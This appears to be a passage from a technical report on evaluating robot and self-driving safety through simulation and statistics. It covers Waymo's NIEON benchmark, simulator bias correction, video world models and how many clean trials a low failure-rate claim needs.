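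Collisions are common when the tested car departs from the log and other road users don't react to it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the tested car takes a different path or speed and gets in another road user's way. When the other road users didn't react, 83% of the scenes ended in a collision. The researchers chose scenes with avoidable conflicts, so this isn't the error rate of ordinary log replay. When learned models controlled the other vehicles, the average number of vehicles that hit the tested car through their own fault fell from 0.98 per scene to between 0.14 and 0.62, depending on the model.

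Reactive agents can cause the opposite error by yielding too readily. *Making the World React Realistically* compared simulated drivers with real ones and found that existing simulators got the start of a reaction about right but not its strength. In one leading simulator, drivers reacted about twice as hard as in the logs, with a median peak of 4.7 m/s² instead of 2.3. Suppose the tested car cuts in 12 metres ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster, whose driver brakes after 1.5 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 4.5 metres. Braking at 4.7 m/s² uses up another 2.7 metres and avoids a collision, but braking at 2.3 m/s² would take 5.4 metres, and the cars would collide. The simulation would record the manoeuvre as safe only because the other driver braked unusually hard.

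Simulations that use IDM, a common rule-based driver model, can miss dangerous situations entirely. In a pilot test for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a lead car braked in front of a follower with IDM's default settings, and no contacts occurred, because those settings keep very large gaps. The researchers then varied the followers from timid to aggressive. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM with learned drivers in 2025 and found that IDM had made planners look better than they were and that the planners' ranking changed.

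Reactive agents don't always reduce collisions. *REINS* (2026) tested its driving planner with recorded motorway vehicles that could react within 50 metres of the tested car. With these reactions allowed, the planner's collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9%, and a rival planner's rose from 12.8% to 15.4%.

Yu and colleagues chose to keep their road users non-reactive because simulating reactions for everyone at a busy intersection takes a lot of computing, and because they consider existing models immature and sometimes unstable in dense traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that one prize-winning model produced 0.01 at-fault collisions per scene when it controlled every vehicle, including the tested one, but 0.14 when the tested car moved independently. A model that imitates whole scenes well may therefore still react badly to a car it doesn't control.

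I would run the replay twice, once with the worker repeating his recorded steps and once with a simulated worker who can react. If version B hits him only when he repeats his recorded steps, engineers can check whether he would have had time to react. If B avoids him only when he jumps aside within a quarter of a second, B relies too heavily on his reflexes.

### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

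Waymo uses simulation in two of its methods for judging a new release. One of these, collision avoidance testing, covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company applied this method before starting driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

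The benchmark is a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and always looking at the danger. NIEON's response time comes from recordings of human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprise develops:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end, so NIEON responds sooner to an abrupt event than to a gradual one. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering a, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Waymo simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, whereas a human has to choose without knowing the outcome. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

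The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Most of the company's scenarios begin as sensor recordings from a closed track, where drivers stage a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers can later change the other vehicle's position or speed to make the conflict urgent. Some of the other scenarios come from recordings on public roads, and engineers build a scene entirely in software if staging it would be too dangerous or impractical. The simulator also delays each part of the driving software by the 95th percentile of the computing times measured in the cars, which is a long but realistic delay.

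Waymo counts collisions and serious-injury events separately. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least:

- 5% in a collision between vehicles,
- 1.5% for a child on foot,
- 10% for any other pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

To pass, a release must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The release for San Francisco and Phoenix passed. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the test in which each scenario still counts for or against the release depending on whether the release beats the benchmark, and the minimum passing score differs between groups.

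A release can pass on a group of scenarios while doing worse than NIEON in some of them. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the result isn't a crash rate. The test leaves out secondary crashes, such as a third driver hitting the car after it swerves into the next lane.

Coverage is a bigger concern. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which another road user had started the conflict, and 106 of them (25%) had no counterpart in its collection. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't included. They added the missing cases, but the review could only find situations that the test cars had already encountered.

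Deciding whether a release passes also involves judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new release had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the group still met the criterion. Waymo may well be right, but it relied on its own explanation to accept a worse collision count.

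To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software and lets the car continue even if it is about to hit a soft mannequin. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, so it hasn't braked better. The collision totals could match even if every individual prediction of a collision was wrong, for example if the real car hit the mannequin in scenarios 1 to 5 and the simulated car did so in scenarios 6 to 10. The track tests also use only soft targets, so they don't check collisions between cars.

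### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, used crashes from 2008 to 2017 in and around Chandler, Arizona, where the company was operating. According to Waymo's *Replaying Real Life* (2021), there were 72 crashes, and the software replaced each suitable driver in turn, for a total of 91 simulations.

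In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash without an urgent manoeuvre. This is a modest achievement, because software that follows traffic rules avoids causing many such crashes, for example by stopping at red lights. In the other 39 simulations it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it prevented 82% of the crashes. It made the rest less severe, except where another vehicle struck it from behind.

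*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that included NIEON, using 16 simulated conflicts in which the tested driver had to respond. SAE published the paper in April 2026, but Kusano and colleagues had already cited its NIEON result in 2022, so the software probably dates from 2022 or earlier.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
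|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The lead in prevented collisions rests on a difference of two crashes, which is too few to establish a general advantage over NIEON. A more basic limitation is that the reconstructions all start from crashes that human drivers had. Software could prevent every one of these crashes and still cause new ones in situations that people handle without thinking, and reconstructions of human crashes would not reveal this.

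### Predicted collision risk

Waymo's other method estimates how often a release will crash. It addresses the problem of runs that end in a takeover by simulating what would have happened next. Schwall and colleagues describe the original procedure:

1. Start from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data when the operator took over, and simulate where the software would have driven.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
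3. If it does, replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions, including a response time and limits on braking and steering.
4. If contact still occurs, estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

"Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data" covers 6.1 million miles driven with an operator in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020, all around Phoenix. It used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. More than 99.9% of the takeovers were not needed to avoid contact. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones. None of the 47 was expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, though 8 were serious enough to set off an airbag. Most of the known contacts occurred only in simulation, and leaving those out would lower the rate from 7.6 to about 3 per million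 miles.

The procedure probably undercounts contacts. The third step can remove a contact but never add one, since nobody reacts unless the recorded paths already overlap. Schwall and colleagues also used a single response for each situation, whereas a distracted driver would respond later and might not stop in time. They describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". However, each simulation covers only a few seconds, which leaves less time for errors to grow.

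The 2020 results describe the software that was in the car at the time. Schwall and colleagues could have replayed the takeovers with a newer version but thought this might be misleading, because its developers had already learned from those events.

Favarò and colleagues explain that the prediction now combines observed collisions with simulated outcomes of collisions and near misses from testing and past operation. Waymo compares the predicted rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human rate. It also considers how certain the difference is, whether the release is worse than earlier ones, and how the release behaves in particular kinds of encounter. Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets.

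### Contact, friction and soft objects

A simulator for a robot arm has to calculate what happens when things touch, whereas a driving simulator mostly models vehicles that stay apart. Small differences can change the result of contact. If the robot's finger is a millimetre too high, it may slide over the edge of a plate it was supposed to lift, and every later step of the task then starts from the wrong place.

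Friction adds an unknown that the log may not contain. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. Suppose two fingers squeeze a half-kilogram box with 6 newtons each. To hold it, each finger needs a force of at least

mass × gravity / (2 × friction coefficient)

Two boxes could look identical in the recording but have different friction coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.5, the grip force needed to hold the box is 4.9 newtons, and the box stays in the gripper. With a coefficient of 0.3, the force needed rises to 8.2 newtons, which is more than the gripper applies, so the box falls.

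Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A cloth or a bag of rice has no fixed shape, so the program has to track many points on it and requires values for how stiffly they pull on each other. An engineer can measure some of these quantities by having the real robot push, lift or squeeze the object, but doing this for every object in a warehouse would take longer than many of the tests the simulation was meant to replace.

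### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A biased simulator can still be useful if the developer measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. Let Y be the real result of a trial, between 0 and 1, and f the simulated result of the same trial. The average real result can be split into two parts:

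average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The first part needs only simulation, which is cheap. The second is the simulator's average error, which the developer estimates by running n trials both ways. With N additional simulated trials, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

For example, suppose an arm succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials it succeeds 41 times in simulation (82%) and 35 times in reality (70%). The simulator is 12 points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is 68%. (SureSim's preferred version also includes the paired simulations in the first average.)

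The correction removes the bias on average, however bad the simulator is, but it is only worthwhile if it also reduces the uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. As N grows, the first term disappears, so simulation helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). When real and simulated results vary equally, Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − ρ) times Var(Y), where ρ is their correlation. The correlation then has to exceed 0.5. At zero correlation, the correction doubles the variance.

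Badithela and colleagues tested this on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 objects at a time for the paired trials and computed 90% confidence intervals:

| Controller | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

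The last two rows concern the same controller and simulator. The fourth position was hard in both simulation and reality, which probably accounts for much of the 0.59 correlation. Without that position, the simulator was no use for predicting which trials would go well. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation found in one set of tests will hold in another, even on the same robot.

The guarantee also requires the paired and additional trials to come from the same population. Here the additional objects came from digital libraries and only resembled the real ones, so the condition held approximately at best. The method also doesn't suit rare harms. For the controller trained on one task, simulation narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which is still too wide to estimate a rate as low as the warehouse robot's, which had contacts in 0.04% of its runs.

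### Learned video simulators

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested robots inside video models. The model receives an image of the scene and the robot's next movements, then generates the images that should follow. The controller receives these images and chooses its next movements. Researchers don't have to enter the mass of a cup or the stiffness of a cloth, because the model has learned from recordings how such objects usually behave.

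Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive safety-related test so far. The researchers adapted the company's Veo video model to a two-armed robot with four cameras, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller. People judged whether each 8-second generated video showed success. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low. All versions did badly with unfamiliar objects and were harder to tell apart.

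The researchers then edited hazards into the scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same. This is a valuable way to find unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone, but they report examples and not rates, so it is unknown how many unsafe acts the simulator would miss. A developer can act on a hazard found in simulation but can't treat a clean result as evidence of safety.

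Other simulators make tasks too easy. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), controllers did better in both video models tested than on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes videos in which a failed grasp turns into a completed task. Additional training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues saw another fault, in which an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one.

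Many of these papers report a correlation between predicted and real success. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each controller, and also predicted broadly the right mix of failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each with 90 matched trials, but with so few controllers a rough 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.998. That test covered prediction but not closed-loop control, because the video model received each controller's whole sequence of actions and the controller never had to react to the generated images.

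A high correlation between simulated and real failure rates doesn't mean the simulated rates are accurate. If every simulated rate were exactly half the real one, the correlation would be 1, but every controller would look twice as safe as it is.

### What a developer has to show about the simulator

Before simulated runs count as evidence for version B, the developer has to document more than the simulator's general quality, which the UN rules on simulation already cover for cars. The following checks each address a different source of error:

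- Given the same commands, the simulated robot moves like the real one on the floors, at the speeds and with the loads in the claim.
- Given recorded and simulated sensor data from the same scene, version B issues nearly the same commands.
- Simulated people react as late and as weakly as real people sometimes do, including when the robot does something unusual.
- In matched real and simulated tests of version B, the outcomes agree scene by scene, and some of the tests end in failure. A simulator that always predicts success would agree perfectly with tests that all succeed.

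The developer must check the simulator against runs that were not used to tune it. The checks should also measure whatever the safety case claims. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes judging a video simulator by whether it preserves the ranking, success and "risk profile" of controllers. Good results on ranking and success don't establish that the simulator preserves the risk profile.

An earlier check may not apply to a new controller. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. For example, Version B could learn to squeeze past simulated workers who always step back. The developer therefore has to repeat at least the matched tests for each release candidate.

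Suppose version B then completes 10,000 simulated runs without a contact. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), such a result applies only to the tested version, scenarios, environment, controller and amount of exposure, and does not establish that the real-world collision rate is zero. If the 10,000 runs are small variations of 50 recorded scenes, the developer has evidence about only 50 situations.

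## How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose version B completes its clean runs on the real warehouse floor, in a different situation each time. The contact rate the developer can then claim depends on the number of runs. A claim about serious injuries usually requires more runs than the developer can carry out.

### Clean runs

If B's true chance of a contact in one run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out every value of p that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the contact rate is

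1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Gao and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, a robot could still fail in up to 13.9% of trials after 20 without a failure, and in up to 5.8% after 50. Researchers who report success rates usually give a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. For 20 successes in 20 trials, that interval runs from 83.2% to 100%.

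For the warehouse robot, with its 30-second runs, the limit works out as follows:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 contact in 100 runs | 299 | 2.5 |
| Fewer than 1 contact in 1,000 runs | 2,995 | 25 |
| Fewer than 1 contact in 10,000 runs | 29,956 | 250 |
| Fewer than 1 serious injury in 10 million runs | about 30 million | 250,000 |

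Ten robots driving day and night could finish the 250 hours in little more than a day, but they would need almost three years to test the claim about injuries.

A controller that meets the claimed limit can easily fail this test. If B's true rate were 1 contact in 20,000 runs, half the claimed limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a contact. If its rate were a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%. The developer can decide beforehand to allow some contacts, but the test then needs more runs, about 47,400 with one contact allowed or 91,500 with four.

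The same trade-off exists at lower standards. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a procedure for testing controllers bought from other companies, calculates that 45 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If one trial fails, the buyer needs 77 trials in total, and if ten fail, 306. At 95% confidence, the buyer needs 59 trials even if none fail.

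Version A's 4 contacts in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2 in 10,000. If the true contact rates were 4 in 10,000 for A and 2 in 10,000 for B, the developer would need roughly 118,000 runs of each version, or almost 1,000 hours per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Claims that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, applied this arithmetic to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a developer needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one test unit 342,000 years, or a thousand units 342 years. They also considered a popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that the others can outvote a faulty one. This works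 only if the versions seldom fail together, and showing that would take a similarly impossible amount of testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t failure-free hours should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to another s failure-free hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the probability of another thousand is therefore 1/2, but the probability of another billion is only about one in a million.

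*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to support a safety claim. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet can cover it in service, but the developer needs the evidence before service starts, and will probably have changed the software many times before the test driving is finished.

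These arguments show that test runs alone can't support a claim of a very low failure rate, but they don't show that the systems are dangerous.

### Adding what the developer already knows

A Bayesian analysis can take into account what engineers already know about a system before testing. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The answer can depend heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely know enough to justify a complete one. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior that agrees with such a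 statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the warehouse developer is confident to degree θ, before any test, that B has fewer than 1 contact in 100,000 runs, and wants to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where clean runs have most difficulty exposing it. After n clean runs, the confidence in the claim is then at least

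θ × 0.99999ⁿ / (θ × 0.99999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.9999ⁿ)

To bring this to 95%, the developer needs the following:

| Confidence beforehand in fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the prior can reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the method could bring road testing down to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high. But the developer has to justify that confidence, and the claim in the prior is ten times stricter than the one under test. The evidence for the prior must also be separate from the test runs, or the same runs are counted twice.

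Version A's log gives an estimate of 1.1 to 10.2 contacts in 10,000 runs, so the developer would need some other reason to believe that B is at least ten times safer than A. Good development records may be a reason for confidence, but no established rule converts AMLAS documents into a probability such as 80%. The developer also can't assume a substantial chance that the software has no faults at all, which would be the strongest kind of prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this possibility in simple protection software, but not in self-driving cars, because they rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

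"95% confidence" also means different things in the two kinds of analysis. In a Bayesian analysis, it means the claim has a 95% probability of being true, given the prior. In a classical analysis, it means a controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A safety case should therefore state which meaning applies.

### Dependent runs

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but even separate runs may not be. Suppose the developer records 10,000 clean runs in 100 shifts of 100 runs, and the main danger is something that lasts for a whole shift, such as a dirty scanner or a wet floor. The runs then count as 100 trials, one per shift, and the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of shifts are dangerous.

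Failures that come close together are a warning sign that trials may not be independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consecutive failures increase the further testing needed by more than the same number of scattered failures. Engineers can enforce independence in simulation, as GS and colleagues do by restarting the simulator for every trial and drawing a new starting position and new disturbances. In physical tests, developers can spread the runs over different days, robots and sites, and count a whole shift as one trial if they doubt that its runs are independent.

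### A different domain or a different controller

A limit on the contact rate also depends on future runs having a similar mix of conditions to the test runs. If 5% of the 29,956 clean runs took place at night, the developer has about 1,500 night runs, which are consistent with a night-time rate as high as 20 contacts in 10,000 runs. If the same robot, unchanged, moved permanently to the night shift, the test runs would no longer support the claim of fewer than 1 contact in 10,000.

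In tests by GS and colleagues, one simulated robot that had to drive to a target failed in 2.9% of 10,000 trials with perfect sensors. The same controller failed in 38.9% of trials with random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range.

Evidence from an old domain can still have some value in a new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. For each season, their assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The safety claim is that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about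 120 summer ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose the 90% by judgement. They support it by noting that 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones are adverse, but the 90% isn't calculated from those figures. Their printed results also seem slightly too high. They give a confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones. But a prior with an 80% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000 satisfies all their assumptions and gives 82.7%.

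They leave changes to the software for future work, which is the harder case for a developer who retrains often. Like the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the evidence to come from the same version of the software, so retraining B resets the count of clean runs to zero unless a separate argument justifies counting the old ones. For the warehouse robot, repeating 250 hours with each release is a lot of testing but possible.

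### The best of many versions

As with the release test on a reweighted log, trying several versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 20 versions all have a true contact rate exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the clean-run test. Testing each version at the stricter 0.25% level corrects for this, but doubles the number of clean runs each version needs, to about 59,900.

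It usually takes fewer trials to choose a version on one set of trials and confirm it on another. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this for teams of robots that exchange different amounts of information. It tests the selected controllers on new scenarios and compares each one, scenario by scenario, with a reference team that shares everything. A controller passes if the lower confidence limit on the difference puts its success rate no more than 5 percentage points below the reference team's. Because all the limits hold together with 95% confidence, the researchers can pick the passing controller that communicates least without a further statistical correction.

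### Stopping early

Most developers watch results as they arrive. Stopping when the results look good makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because each look is another chance for a lucky result. A sequential test lets developers watch continuously by setting a stricter rule for stopping.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, published in March, present such a test for comparing two robot controllers. Each trial gives both controllers a score between 0 and 1. An evidence total starts at 1, and after every pair of trials the program multiplies it by

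1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score)

where ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the program chooses from earlier trials only. If ξ is 0.5, a trial in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, and one in which only the old controller succeeds halves it. The test declares the new controller better when the total reaches 20, which would take eight such wins without a loss. If the new controller is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

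Snyder and colleagues applied their test and others to earlier results from the Toyota Research Institute, which had compared two controllers on five simulated and five real tasks. The table gives the total number of trials, with any undecided comparison counted in full:

| | Originally run | Sequential, pass or fail | Sequential, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

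The figures in the pass-or-fail column come from an earlier test, STEP, which is more efficient for such results. On the real robot, an older general-purpose test needed 260 graded trials, fewer than the new test did.

These savings apply to comparisons. A sequential test can reject a bad controller early, but it can't shorten the run of contact-free trials needed to accept a good one. If the developer declared B safe after 10,000 runs without contact, a controller with a true contact rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 37% of the time. The minimum therefore remains 29,956 runs, however often the developer checks the results.

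The test also assumes that trials are independent and that conditions don't change. Its 5% limit applies to the probability of declaring an improvement when there is none, which is what Snyder and colleagues' proof establishes. Their main theorem, as printed, instead limits the probability that a declared improvement is not real. This second probability can be much higher than 5%. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes, of which 5 are real improvements that the test detects. The test may also approve about 5 of the other 95, so about half of the approved changes would not be improvements.

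### Grading the outcome

The graded trials in the table gave credit for each completed part of a task. Grading distinguishes a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, while a pass-or-fail test counts both as failures. In a simulated task of putting away fruit, the graded comparison needed 10 trials per controller, while the pass-or-fail comparison needed 40. On a real apple-cutting task, the graded test reached a decision after 29 trials, but the pass-or-fail tests were still undecided after 50.

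Using grades adds the assumption that the grade measures what the developer cares about. The Toyota tasks had six to eight possible grades, and each part of a task counted equally. A robot could gain points for progress while swinging the knife closer to someone's hand. A warehouse developer could grade runs by the closest distance to a person instead of counting contacts, which would show sooner whether B drives closer to people than A does. Estimating a contact rate from those distances would require the same kind of assumption as estimating injuries from near misses.

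### Making rare failures common

In simulation, the developer can also make dangerous events more frequent and correct the estimate afterwards. Suppose a worker steps out from a blind corner in 1 run in 1,000. The developer makes this happen in half of 1,000 simulated runs, and B hits the worker in 20 of those 500. Each run with the worker gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated contact rate from this cause is 20 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.4 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 runs would probably contain about one such worker and no contact. The weights work like those used to re-estimate results from an old log, except that they correct for a change in the surroundings instead of a change in the controller.

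Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, trained software to find the disturbances that lead to failure. In a small simulated grid, a controller had to reach a green square while a block of lava moved around, and it failed in about 0.4% of attempts. Ordinary sampling took 19,306 attempts on average before the estimate of this failure rate settled, while their method took 552 and varied less between repetitions.

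The method requires a simulator in which the engineer knows the real probability of each disturbance and can change it. Xu and colleagues knew how the lava in their simulator moved, but the warehouse developer has to estimate how often workers step out. If the developer estimates 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 2 in 1,000, the true contact rate is twice the estimated rate. The estimate also excludes any cause of contact that the simulator leaves out, however many runs the developer adds.

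### Trial counts in robot learning

Snyder and colleagues put the usual number of trials for robot arms at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which reported experiments on real robots. The survey found no trial count in 19 of those 89. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

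These trial counts are also too small for most comparisons. Abuelsamen calculates that a researcher needs about 100 trials to estimate one success rate to within 10 percentage points. With 20 trials of each controller, success rates 20 points apart are not statistically distinguishable. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each controller.

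The Toyota Research Institute is stricter, running 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task and controller. The order is random, and the people running the trials don't know which controller is in use. Its researchers warn, in a passage Abuelsamen quotes, that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". Others have begun to follow parts of this practice. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of robot memory, uses 50 or 100 simulated trials per task and plots its results in the Toyota style.

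These counts can be enough for research that compares methods, but they are weak evidence of safety. Even 200 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, about 37 times version A's observed contact rate.

### CORE-RL: 10,000 trials for each setting

GS and colleagues, who published their procedure in October 2026, test on a much larger scale, though only in simulation. They trained controllers with four reinforcement-learning methods for each of three machines, then ran 10,000 trials of every controller at each level of noise. A trial fails if the machine doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget, a limit on the total penalty for unsafe behaviour. A controller therefore can't pass by stopping early to avoid penalties or by completing the task unsafely. One controller for a four-legged machine failed its task in only 1.5% of trials but exceeded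 the safety budget in 99.8%.

To pass, a controller must have an upper limit on its failure rate of at most 5%. The best controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of trials, but its upper limit was 5.1%, so it was rejected. The limit includes an allowance for testing nine noise settings at once. Without that allowance, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

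The safety budget affects the result far more than this statistical refinement does. GS and colleagues used a budget of 100, although they had trained the safety-aware controllers against a limit of 25. For the four-legged machine's best controller under deliberately disruptive noise, the average upper limit on the failure rate was 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 79.5% with a budget of 25. Because the budget defines failure, it has to be justified even when ten thousand trials give a precise failure rate.

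### RoboGate and zero collisions

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, published in March by the company AgentAI, proposes a pass-or-fail check before a robot arm enters a factory. A controller must meet five thresholds:

- It grasps successfully in at least 92% of trials.
- It takes at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline controller.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of trials.
- It misses the object at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

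The check uses 68 simulated scenarios. A controller that succeeded in 63 of them (92.6%) would meet the first threshold, but its true success rate could be as low as about 85%, even if the scenarios were a random sample.

Kim tested seven vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All seven failed every scenario, including a model that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator. Kim blames differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the test set-up, because a conventional scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. But that controller didn't need the software that passes images to the models and converts their commands, so that software could still be at fault.

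Three of the seven models had no collisions, but they missed the object every time, so they never carried anything past an obstacle. An arm that was switched off would have had no collisions either. RoboGate still rejects these models because of the 92% threshold, but its overall score gives 25 points out of 100 for having no collisions, and the best of the three scored 49 without completing a task.

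A controller that did the work and had no collisions in 68 scenarios would provide better evidence. If the scenarios were independent and typical of the factory, the upper limit on its collision rate would be 4.3%, or about 1 in 23 tasks. But the scenarios are not a random sample of factory work, because Kim chose 20 ordinary scenarios, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial ones and 23 with random variations.

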